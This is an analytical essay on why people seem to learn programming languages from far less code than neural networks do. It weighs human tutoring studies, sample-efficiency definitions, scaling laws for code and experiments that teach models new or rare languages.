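# Why people learn a programming language from far less code than neural networks do

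## What does it mean to say that people learn from less data?

People and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both learn to write computer code, but people seem to need far less of it to learn from. A person with a tutorial may write a first working program in an afternoon, while a language model learns from more code than anyone could read in a lifetime. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a version of this contrast in the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel wrote that once you have an education, "you don't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language". AI systems do, according to Patel, even after they have absorbed a large part of the internet.

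The professors stand for a real industry. Patel describes companies that pay experts to write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their own reasoning. They use hundreds of experts or more for each skill, even one as narrow as polishing Word files. AI developers then train their models on the results. But Patel gives no figure for a programming language, and the amount of data a developer buys is not the minimum a model needs. A company selling a coding assistant wants it to work for every customer and will keep buying examples as long as they help, while a student may only want the program to run. The claim could still be right, but checking it requires settling what counts as having learned the language and what each learner knew at the start.

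### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. The line "total = total + 1" might become five tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Training compares that forecast with the token that really does come next. The usual measure of error is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If q was 0.5, the error is about 0.69; if q was 0.01, it is about 4.6. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight went up slightly, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

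new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program then repeats the process on more text. Whatever the network learns about Python builds up from many small corrections. Nobody writes a rule such as "Python marks a block of code by indenting it" into the network.

Small corrections can't be the whole reason networks need so much data, because networks sometimes learn a text very quickly. Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that a model like GPT-3, from 2020, can memorise entire pages after training on them once, which hardly any person can do.

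A model can be trained on or given code at three stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the network learns to predict text from a huge corpus that includes public code. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as the hired experts' examples. Some of this later training works by trial and error: the model produces many attempts at a problem, a checking program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Patel regards this trial and error as a way of manufacturing data.

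In-context learning, the third, changes no weights. Someone pastes a manual or a few sample programs into the model's input, and the model uses them in its answer. Removing the manual from the input leaves the network as it was before. People have no such clean division between using a manual and learning from it, since someone who reads one today will usually remember some of it next week.

Patel's example of the hundred professors is about fine-tuning. A pretrained model might need an enormous number of examples to learn a language by updating its weights, yet still write passable programs in that language when given the manual in its input. Whether a model can learn a language from little data therefore depends on whether "learn" means updating its weights or using the manual in its input.

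### Counting samples

Let n(T, p, K) be the smallest number of samples with which a learner that has prior experience K reaches performance p on task T. A lower n means higher sample efficiency. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) similarly defines the efficiency of algorithms that learn video games and simulated movement as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Dorner fixed the score and counted the samples because needing half as many samples for the same score means twice the efficiency, but doubling a video game score may not mean playing twice as well.

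Dorner's formula leaves out K. This matters little for game-playing programs that start from random weights, but it would matter a lot for people, who always start with some knowledge.

The gap between people and models is then a ratio:

gap = n(T, p, K) for the model ÷ n(T, p, K) for the person

with each learner's own K filled in. Until someone fixes T, p and the two Ks, this ratio has no value, large or small.

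"Learning a programming language" leaves T unclear, because it describes both an experienced Java programmer picking up a similar language and a twelve-year-old meeting loops for the first time. The value of p can vary too, as a program that prints a greeting sets a much lower bar than a payroll system that must work reliably in use. The choice of p matters even when comparing machines. Dorner found that sample efficiency on a set of 57 Atari games had been doubling every 10 months or every 18, depending on which earlier program's score served as the target. The ratio stops being useful at the extremes, because a model that already writes the language well enough has n = 0, and a learner that never reaches p has no finite n.

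The size of the gap also depends on whether we count problems or attempts. Patel observes that a student might work a textbook problem once or twice, while one common training method has the model generate hundreds to thousands of attempts at each problem. Counting attempts therefore makes the gap hundreds of times larger than counting problems does.

The biggest differences come from how K is treated. Marginal data, n(T, p, K), is the extra data a learner needs for one new skill, given what it has already learned. Total data is everything the learner has received since it began to learn, which is the size of K plus n. In an example with invented numbers, the task is to write twenty short programs in an unfamiliar language, and the required performance is that fifteen of them work.

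| Learner | Tokens before the new language | Extra tokens needed | Ratio to the person, total data | Ratio to the person, marginal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 million | 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Model A | 10 trillion | 200,000 | about 100,000 | 4 |
| Model B | 10 trillion | 5 billion | about 100,000 | 100,000 |

The person needs about 100,000 times less total data than Model A, but on marginal data they differ by a factor of four. Model B's total looks the same as Model A's, even though Model B needs 25,000 times as much material to learn the new language, because the earlier reading makes up nearly all of both totals. You can therefore tell almost nothing from the totals about how easily either model would learn a new language.

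Counting all the data also overstates how much went into learning the language. Most of what Model A read had nothing to do with programming, and the model learned translation, chemistry and cookery from it as well. The same is true of the person's childhood experience. We can't work out from either total how much data a learner would need to learn only this language, starting from nothing, and nobody could run that experiment on a person.

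Patel makes both kinds of comparison. One is between the tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model and the 200 million or so that a person hears and reads while growing up. The remark about professors is the other kind, and Patel uses it to answer the objection that evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining for us, so that a model needs its trillions of tokens only to catch up. Patel replies that even if that is true, it doesn't explain why a model that *has* caught up needs so much data for each further skill. This is a better argument than the one from totals, but it depends on the marginal figures being right.

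### What a learner brings with it

An example shows why K makes such a difference to n. A learner first meets a new language through a few lines that print messages, and each line ends in a semicolon. Perhaps every statement in the language must end in one (rule A). Or perhaps only printing statements must, and programmers put one on other lines about half the time (rule B). The lines fit both rules equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one such generalisation over another that fits the same data.

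This preference can be expressed numerically as a prior, the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing the new data. Suppose the learner then sees more lines that end in semicolons and print nothing. Each line is twice as probable under rule A as under rule B, so by Bayes's rule it doubles the odds in favour of A. A learner who began at even odds needs seven such lines to become 99% sure of A. A C programmer, used to semicolons everywhere, might begin at 64 to 1 in favour and need only one. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against would need seventeen. All three learners update on the same kind of evidence in the same way, so n differs between them only because their priors do.

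Some of a learner's bias comes from experience and so belongs to K. The rest is built in, by genes in people and by the design of the network and its training procedure in models. So a person and a model could in principle have identical experience and still need different numbers of samples. People usually mean this remaining difference when they call the brain a better learner, and it is much harder to isolate than a ratio of token counts.

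François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed defining intelligence as this kind of efficiency. He objected that AI researchers were testing skill at tasks they knew about in advance, which a developer can produce by building in unlimited knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He would instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise on those tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

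The third of those factors has an exact definition. Take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material, and the shortest that does well enough on the test. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(test program, given the practice program) ÷ H(test program)

where H is the length of the shortest description of a program in some fixed computer language. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is 0. If having it saves no work at all, the difficulty is 1. Practising on short lists of numbers and then sorting longer ones would come out near the bottom of this scale, provided the shortest method for the short lists also works on the long ones. No general procedure computes H exactly, so the formula is more use for thinking clearly than for taking measurements, and Chollet did not put the definition forward as the one true account of intelligence.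 A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The comparison between people and models can go ahead whichever of them is right.

Chollet argues that a fair test of intelligence for both people and machines should draw only on knowledge that people are born with: that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. It should use no language or learned symbols. A programming language consists of learned symbols, and people come to it after years of reading, while neural networks come to it after training on trillions of tokens. Nobody can subtract the effects of that experience, so learning a programming language is a poor test of intelligence in Chollet's sense. It can still measure marginal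 data if each learner's K is described as fully as possible.

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests built on Chollet's idea, has players try unfamiliar puzzle games and counts the actions they take. Its 2026 report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. The model-to-human ratio for this task, measured in actions, is therefore below one, but the comparison excludes any level Astra did not complete.

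### Rival explanations

Patel thinks that people are on a different scaling curve. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, and Patel argues that under the known laws no increase in size would reduce the data needed to human amounts. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a better algorithm is missing. Byrnes notes that the human cortex handles everything from vision to running companies and that nobody knows how it works, and infers that there is an undiscovered way of learning that is simpler and far more powerful, and that might need only a single gaming graphics card even for training. Samuel Knoche argues in the 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. In Knoche's view, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours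 is fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. Branwen suspects that developers train networks in the wrong regime, so that today's models settle early into memorised shortcuts. A vastly larger network, trained on a small and varied dataset with large changes to its weights, might get past memorising and find the underlying rules, though Branwen labels this idea "unlikely".

These positions are closer than they sound. Byrnes agreed with Knoche that comparing the teenager's thirty hours with a self-driving company's data is "apples-and-oranges", because the teenager also has a life's experience, and Knoche accepts that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. Branwen thinks that networks learn from small data roughly as well as people do in narrow, like-for-like comparisons, which makes the amount of data in pretraining more puzzling. They disagree most about how much of the gap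 would remain if a person and a model came to the new language equally well prepared. Patel expects a great deal of it to remain, while Knoche expects rather little.

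## How much code does a person need to learn a programming language?

After seven and a half hours of lessons, a typical beginner can write roughly half of a small program. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) recruited 42 adults who had never programmed and gave them ten 45-minute sessions of an online Python course. Five people dropped out, and the researchers excluded one more whose pace was far from everyone else's, leaving 36.

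The learners typed code into interactive exercises and had to score at least 50% on the quizzes to move on. Anyone who got stuck could ask for a hint, then read a forum where other users had discussed the exercise, and finally press a button that corrected the code. Afterwards, each learner had 30 minutes to write a rock-paper-scissors game for one player against the computer, without notes or hints. They could run and test their code, and the instructions split part of the task into steps. Scores averaged 57% and ranged from 1% to 92%.

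Prat and colleagues gave every learner the same amount of time and let the amount of material vary. The fastest learner moved through the course two and a half times as quickly as the slowest, and so saw much more Python. Faster learners wrote better games (the correlation was 0.79), but this may be partly because they had covered more of the course. Learning speed in this experiment is therefore a poor guide to sample efficiency.

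The learners had also taken tests beforehand. In a statistical model of how fast they learned, aptitude for foreign languages accounted for 43% of the differences between them, reasoning about abstract patterns for another 13%, and numeracy for 6%.

That ranking is shaky because the study had 36 people, and replacing a few of them could have changed the order. Taken one at a time, the reasoning test correlated more strongly with speed (0.66) than the language test did (0.56), and numeracy was not far behind (0.52). For the quality of the finished game, reasoning ranked first by a wide margin.

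### A few uses for each rule

Some of the most detailed counts of human practice come from a tutoring program that taught the programming language Lisp at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues broke the skill of writing Lisp into rules of the form "if this is the goal, type that". In Lisp, the command car returns the first item of a list and cdr returns the rest. So if the goal is to get the second item, the rule is to type car and then work on getting the rest of the list. The program compared everything a student typed with what its rules would produce, so the researchers could count how often each student had used each rule.

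Conrad and Anderson, in *The Process of Learning LISP* (1988), followed 43 students through a one-semester introductory course. Each student solved 125 problems, had to learn about 200 rules, and produced about 3,400 recorded steps, most of them a single typed symbol. That averages 17 uses per rule. The number of rules depends on how finely researchers divide the skill. Anderson, in *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), put it at about 500 for a modest semester's course, which would lower the average to about seven.

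For rules that were new in a lesson, Conrad and Anderson fitted this formula to the time students took over each correct step:

seconds = 23.0 × 0.94^L × O^−0.30 × P^−0.15

L is the lesson number, O is the number of opportunities the student has had to use the rule in that lesson, and P is the step's position in the program. Under the formula, the second use of a rule is about 19% faster than the first. The measured drop in time was larger, about a third, and later gains were small. Anderson found the same pattern in errors, which fell sharply from the first use to the second and slowly after that. He warned, though, that the way the researchers averaged the data might exaggerate the initial drop.

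Each lesson also cuts the time for a new rule by 6%, so a rule that students first meet in lesson 12 takes about half as long as one from lesson 1. Conrad and Anderson called this "learning to learn" and suggested that students had picked up a general pattern for Lisp commands and could fit each new command into it. Times rose again in lessons on conditionals and recursion, where the old pattern no longer matched the code. The formula accounts for only 18% of the variation in times, so it would predict any one student's performance badly.

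Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, estimated how many uses it takes to learn a rule. Their 25 students were taking a first college programming class and worked through the opening sections of the Lisp course. The model assumes that a student either knows a rule or doesn't, and never forgets one. If p is the chance that the student knows the rule from reading alone, and t is the chance of learning it at each use, then

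chance of knowing the rule after n uses = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − t)^n

Among students who later did well on a test, p averaged 0.63 and t averaged 0.53, which gives a 96% chance of knowing a rule after three uses. The tutor counted a rule as mastered at 95%. The weaker students averaged 0.49 and 0.48 and would need four uses to pass that level. Hard rules took many more uses. For building new lists inside a function, p and t were 0.31 and 0.35 in the stronger group, which would need seven uses, and 0.03 and 0.22 in the weaker group, which would need twelve.

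Similar numbers turn up outside Lisp. In 2023 Ken Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students of mathematics, science, languages and computing. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. The typical student got 65% right on the first attempt at a component of a skill and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13, and one at the 75th percentile about four. Learning rates hardly seemed to differ between students, so Koedinger's group concluded that people differ mainly in how much they know at the start.

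Lee and colleagues confirmed the differences in starting knowledge but not the similarity in learning rates. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each component, the estimated spread in learning rates more than doubled in the typical dataset. In one online college computing course, students improved by 0.157 per attempt in short runs of practice and by 0.013 in long ones, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong). Going from 65% to 80% correct takes a gain of about 0.77, or five attempts at the first rate and about sixty at the second. Learning may slow down with practice, or the students who practise longest may be the ones who are stuck.

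### An estimate for a first course

The Lisp records cover what students typed but not what they read, so an estimate of all the code they saw depends partly on assumptions about how much they read.

Corbett and Anderson print a typical exercise, in which the student defines a function that replaces the first item of a list. The answer takes two lines, eight coding steps and about 16 tokens, counting parentheses. At four steps and eight tokens per line, the 3,400 steps in the semester course make 850 lines, or roughly seven per problem. The low case below starts from that total. The high case assumes a heavier course, with no tutor to catch mistakes early, in which students write three versions of everything and read ten lines of other people's code for each line they finish.

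| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 850 lines | 2,500 lines |
| Code typed, with failed versions | 850 × 1 = 850 lines | 2,500 × 3 = 7,500 lines |
| Code read | 850 × 1 = 850 lines | 2,500 × 10 = 25,000 lines |
| All code | 1,700 lines | 32,500 lines |
| Tokens per line | 8 | 12 |
| All code, in tokens | about 14,000 | 390,000 |
| Explanation, in words | 30,000 | 400,000 |
| Explanation, in tokens | 40,000 | about 530,000 |
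| Total | about 54,000 tokens | about 920,000 tokens |

The low estimate for explanation is based on a short printed tutorial, and the high estimate on a 100,000-word textbook plus 40 hours of lectures at 125 words a minute. Both assume a ratio of four tokens to three English words.

The ratio of code read to code written is the weakest assumption. Raising it from ten to thirty in the high case would add 600,000 tokens. But reading speed limits the total regardless of the course. A student who spent 150 hours on the course and read without a break at 240 words a minute would cover about 2.9 million tokens. The same calculation gives at most 144,000 tokens for the Python learners' seven and a half hours, much of which they spent typing and thinking.

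So a first course probably involves between tens of thousands and a million tokens, and code may make up less than half of them. The course teaches students to solve short exercises. These tokens are marginal data, in the sense used earlier.

### What people receive besides code

Students learn a lot from explanations as well as from practice. Corbett and Anderson estimated that students knew about half the rules from reading, before they first used them. Some of that may be everyday knowledge, since most people already understand what a list is. In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak points out that the learning rate measured in the Koedinger study leaves out whatever students learned from instruction before they started practising. Two students can have the same measured rate even if one understood the explanation much better and needs far fewer problems.

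Worked examples give beginners something to copy and adapt. Anderson describes students who solve the problem at the end of a textbook section by going back to an example in the section and matching its parts to those of the problem, sometimes without ever memorising the example. In his theory, doing this turns a fact students have read into a rule they can use.

Correction also matters. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1996) reports an experiment that isolates its effect. Four groups attempted the same Lisp exercises. The tutor corrected one group's mistakes immediately, marked another's but let the students carry on, and helped a third only on request. The fourth group could run their code and ask whether a solution was right, but got no advice. The first three groups scored between 55% and 58% on later tests, and the fourth scored 43%.

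The fourth group had also failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues think this explains the lower scores, and that those students might have caught up with enough extra time. If they are right, correction mostly saves time. It would still reduce the number of samples a student needs, because a student without advice has to write more failed programs to learn the same rule. The fourth group was learning a little like a model trained by trial and error.

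Most of the human data come from people who had this kind of help. Paulo Carvalho, one of Koedinger's co-authors, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the systems in that study created favourable conditions, in which students answered questions and got immediate feedback. A person with only source code to learn from would presumably need much more of it.

### Students who never get there

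These averages also leave out many people who give up. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*, a 2024 study, cites statistics suggesting that as many as half of the students who enrol in introductory programming courses worldwide drop them. Some leave for reasons such as money or timetables, so the dropout rate doesn't measure how many couldn't learn. But averages that include only those who finish will make people look like more efficient learners than they are.

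Finishing a course doesn't guarantee learning much either. One of the Python learners completed all ten sessions but scored 1% on the game. In the Lisp course, students needed 1 to 49 exercises beyond the required 40 before the tutor counted the rules as mastered. Those who needed more extra exercises still tended to do worse on the test afterwards, with a correlation of −0.44. Corbett and Anderson suspected that some students had learned narrow rules that worked in the tutor's exercises but not elsewhere. At least for these 25 students, the correlation is evidence against Anderson's 1993 claim that students whom practice had brought to the same level did equally well on tests outside the tutor.

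Expertise takes far longer than a course. Anderson cites psychologist John Hayes's estimate that mastery takes about ten years in most professional fields. Ten years at 1,500 hours a year, all spent reading at 240 words a minute, would be about 290 million tokens. Programmers don't spend all their working time reading, so the true figure must be well below that, but it could still be hundreds of times what a first course requires. The claim that people learn to program from very little code is true of short exercises but much less true of professional work.

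### Learning a second language

Patel's remark about picking up a new language without a hundred professors fits an experienced programmer better than a beginner. *Learning and Teaching Programming*, a 2003 review, helps to explain why. It reports that experts organise what they know around underlying methods, such as the type of algorithm, and pay less attention to surface details such as syntax. A programmer who knows how to keep a running total inside a loop doesn't have to relearn the idea in each language.

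In experiments reported in *Knowledge Transfer among Programming languages*, people who knew Lisp had a significant advantage in learning Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the system searches for answers. Those who knew Lisp better also seemed to learn Prolog faster.

Knowing one language can also mislead someone learning another. In Python, `==` checks whether two pieces of text are the same. In Java, it checks whether they are the same object in memory, so the comparison can be false even when the text matches. Because the symbol is familiar, a Python programmer learning Java can easily use it to compare text and have trouble noticing the mistake.

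Programmers learning a new language seem to have more trouble with planning programs than with syntax. In *A study of transfer of skill between programming languages* (Scholtz, 1989), programmers repeatedly tried a plan in a new language, failed and revised it. They had trouble with syntax too but got past it more easily. Some of their solutions suggested that they were still thinking in terms of earlier languages. In *An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language* (Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 1992), the novices knew some Pascal, and differences between the plans required in Pascal and in the new language predicted their difficulties. When the new language was very different, building a plan from scratch tended to work better than recalling an old one.

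A rough calculation suggests that, in the easier cases, a programmer might learn the rules of a new language in a few hours of practice. Suppose the language has 200 rules and the programmer already knows three quarters of them from other languages. If each of the remaining 50 takes four to twelve uses to learn, as in the Lisp estimates, the programmer needs 200 to 600 steps, or 50 to 150 lines of code. At 20 seconds a step, close to the time students took over a simple rule in their first Lisp lesson, that is one to three and a half hours of coding. The three quarters is a guess, and it would be too high for someone moving from Python to Prolog. The calculation covers only short exercises and leaves out the libraries and tools needed to use the language at work.

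## How much code does a neural network need when it learns by training?

Developers now train coding models on trillions of tokens of code, but a model needs far less to write simple programs. One model from 2023 learned to write short Python functions from about 7 billion tokens, and researchers have since taught an already trained model the basics of an unfamiliar language with fewer than 30 million tokens.

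### How the collections grew

OpenAI made Codex in 2021 by training a version of GPT-3 on a further 100 billion tokens of Python. On its first attempt at each problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automated tests. StarCoder, released in 2023, was trained on a trillion tokens in more than 80 programming languages. Its code came from The Stack, a public collection from the code-sharing site GitHub.

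The Stack has grown quickly since. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* puts the part meant for training at about 200 billion tokens in the first version, 550 billion in the second and 4.9 trillion in the third, which covers public code up to August 2025. Part of the last increase comes from fixing a bug that had made the second version's developers discard more files than they intended. Counts also vary with what people include, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives the second version about 900 billion tokens.

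Microsoft's phi-1, also from 2023, is the best-known attempt to use less code. Microsoft trained it on about 6 billion tokens of code and web text, which a classifier had picked for their teaching value, and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. With a tenth as many weights as Codex, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval. But the 7 billion tokens don't include the much larger corpus from which GPT-3.5 had learned to program.

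Developers kept selecting good teaching material but used much larger collections of it. *CodeGraph* (2026) describes Stack-Edu, which contains 125 billion tokens from instructive files that a classifier picked from The Stack. JetBrains trained its model Mellum2 on 10.6 trillion tokens of text, code and mathematics. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the code included synthetic explanations and translations between programming languages. The 7-billion-weight model in *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) learned from 18 trillion tokens, half of them code. That is nearly twice as much code as the whole training part of The Stack contains.

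### How much each language gets

LoopCoder-v2's 9 trillion tokens of code cover 103 languages. The ten languages with the most code account for 69.5% of the tokens, an average of about 630 billion each. The other 93 average about 30 billion each, and the smallest must have far fewer.

Models score lower in programming languages with less public code, though their scores don't fall in proportion to the amount of code. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) translated 227 of the harder problems from an existing test into nine programming languages. The table shows the share of problems that each of two models solved in one attempt, and the number of public GitHub repositories (project folders) in each language in July 2025.

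| Language | Repositories | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 71% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 73% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 48% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 62% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 32% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 48% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 33% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Python has nearly a thousand times as many repositories as Racket, and the models solve about twice as many Python problems. Racket has only eight times as many repositories as Gleam, but the Gleam scores are close to zero. In March 2024, the latest known cut-off for the models' training data, GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit repositories, so the models had probably seen even less Gleam than the table indicates. The first few thousand repositories therefore seem to improve scores much more than the next few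 million.

The number of repositories is only a rough measure of the amount of training data, since model developers filter the code and may repeat the rarer languages. The amount of code also can't be the only influence on how well a model does. Three of the four models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested did better on Lua than on R, which has more repositories, perhaps because Lua is more like Python. o3-mini solved more than twice as many Haskell problems as Qwen 2.5 Coder, although OpenAI hasn't said how much Haskell it used to train o3-mini.

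About two-thirds of GPT-4o's wrong programs in Gleam and MoonBit had syntax errors, compared with less than a tenth in most of the established languages. The models may often have had a workable plan but been unable to express it in valid code. Experienced programmers learning a new language, by contrast, tend to have more trouble with planning than with syntax.

### What more code buys

A scaling law makes it possible to say roughly how much an extra token is worth. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of different sizes on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code and measured their prediction error on company code they hadn't seen. One formula they fitted was

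error = 0.219 + 534 ÷ N^0.485 + 76.1 ÷ D^0.298

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor that no amount of size or data would lower, the second is the cost of having a small model, and the third is the cost of having limited data. Doubling D cuts the third term by only 19%, and halving it takes about ten times as much code. (A more flexible formula fitted the results better and had no floor at all, so the equation is a poor guide to anything far outside the range they tested.)

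Luo and colleagues call code "data-hungry". They gave three models the same computing budget but divided it differently between size and data. The model with 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for ordinary text, read 127 billion tokens and had an error of 0.2568. The model with 150 tokens per weight read 341 billion and had the lowest error, 0.2538. At 424 tokens per weight, the error rose again. The researchers think code needs more data because it is so repetitive that a model soon learns the common patterns and then has to read a lot more to find anything new.

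But the winning model was trained on 2.7 times as much code for an improvement of about 1%. A developer with a fixed budget would still choose it, since it is smaller and therefore also cheaper to run. The result doesn't mean a model needs 341 billion tokens before it can program, and much of the code in today's huge collections may produce improvements this small.

Extra training data also helps more in some languages than in others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models, each on 2 to 64 billion tokens of one of seven languages. Python gained the most from extra data. Rust, which makes programmers spell out much more about their data and memory, gained less and levelled off sooner. The floor on error was lowest for C# and highest for Python, with Java, Rust, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript in between. This floor measures how predictable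 the next token is, so a language full of compulsory boilerplate will have a low floor even if correct programs are no easier to write.

### Which languages help each other

Yang and colleagues also tested whether code in one language can replace code in another. They trained one model on 64 billion tokens of a language, seen twice, and another on the same 64 billion seen once plus 64 billion from a second language. For six of the seven languages, the model trained on two languages made fewer errors on the first language, whichever second language they tried. Adding JavaScript improved results on TypeScript, which is JavaScript with added type labels, and vice versa.

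Python was the exception. Adding Java code lowered the error on Python slightly, and adding any of the other five languages raised it slightly. Adding Python code still helped with the other languages.

The most striking result came from pairing Java with C#. Adding C# to the training data cut the error on Java from 0.903 to 0.718, which Yang and colleagues credit to the languages' shared style and similar libraries. But Rust and JavaScript, which are much less like Java, also cut its error by about 12%, which weakens that explanation. Yang and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so the Java-only model may have turned out badly by chance.

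Developers already use these effects. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing a mixture of training code based partly on which programming languages help a model learn others. For rare languages, developers can also create more training code. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns the language Pharo, cites work showing that fine-tuning on programs translated from Python substantially improved models' code in rarer languages, although it remained worse than their code in common ones.

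Luo and colleagues found that adding ordinary prose to the training data improved code prediction when code was scarce but worsened it when code was plentiful.

### Adding a language to a trained model

The nearest equivalent to a programmer learning another language is giving a trained model a little more training. Giagnorio and colleagues tried this with Gleam and MoonBit, using nearly all the up-to-date public code they could find. After removing anything that overlapped with the test problems and adding the official documentation, they had 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

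The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 Coder on each set five times over, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Such training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so they used the "base" version, which had never been taught to follow them. Afterwards they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the instruction-following version and added the difference to their newly trained model. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the instruction-following version directly, using only functions that came with a written description.

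| Language and extra training | Distinct tokens | HumanEval | MBPP (simple problems) | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoonBit, none | 0 | 11% | 18% | 1% |
| MoonBit, described functions | 0.5 million | 35% | 37% | 11% |
| MoonBit, all files and manuals | 13.7 million | 51% | 53% | 33% |
| Gleam, none | 0 | 6% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Gleam, described functions | 3.6 million | 25% | 34% | 3% |
| Gleam, all files and manuals | 28.3 million | 56% | 54% | 26% |
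| Haskell, none | 0 | 49% | 51% | 32% |

With 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit, the model scored slightly higher in MoonBit than in Haskell, which has hundreds of times as many repositories, but still far below its Python scores of 90%, 83% and 71%. The half-million-token result is more surprising, because training on 2,444 short functions was enough to triple the HumanEval score. The model also needed less data to reach a similar level in MoonBit than in Gleam. MoonBit's function headings look a lot like Rust's, and its designers tried to make it easy for AI models to write, so much of it may have resembled code the model had already trained on.

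The rows for all files and manuals differ from the others in method as well as data. Without the borrowed instruction-following, the scores on the harder problems were 26% for MoonBit and 12% for Gleam. Nobody trained the model on a tenth of the files to see how much worse it would do, so it may have needed fewer than the 13.7 million tokens that happened to exist.

### A model that had never read about computers

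Qwen 2.5 Coder could already program well in other languages. A model more comparable to a beginner would read English well but have never seen code. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model close to this. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 in books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a twin, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web text, which includes some code.

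They first tested what talkie could do without training on code. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in its input, followed by a HumanEval problem, and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. All of its correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, the input contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models trained on the old texts did better, but the improvement was slow and they remained far behind models trained on the web.

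Levine and colleagues take the decoding answer as a sign that talkie understood inverse functions. It might have, but the answer is weak evidence because talkie had 100 attempts and changed only one character of a template it could copy.

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm then fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 "trajectories", which are step-by-step records of a coding agent reading files, running commands and editing a project. The tasks came from SWE-smith, a large set of bugs that researchers had planted in real software. After fine-tuning, talkie solved an average of 4.48% of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real faults that people had reported in Python projects. The standard deviation between runs was 0.69 points. The web-trained twin, described in *talkie-web-coder*, solved 5.75% after the same fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points.

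The recipe doesn't state the number of tokens, but it gives enough to estimate it. Training took 2,016 steps on eight processors, with sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. If each processor handled one full sequence per step, that makes

2,016 × 8 × 65,536 ≈ 1.06 billion tokens

and larger batches would raise the figure in proportion. A similar dataset offers a check. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, counted about 5.5 billion tokens in 400,000 SWE-smith trajectories, which would make 1.4 billion for 100,000. So talkie probably saw at least a billion tokens of programming, a good part of it commands and program output.

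These results are too limited to show that reading the web, code included, hardly helped the twin. Talkie solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 problems in its five runs, and the twin solved 31, 23 and 23 in its three. Without its run of 31, the twin would only have matched talkie's two best runs. Both models also failed more than 94% of the problems, so the test can't detect an advantage that shows up only in easier work.

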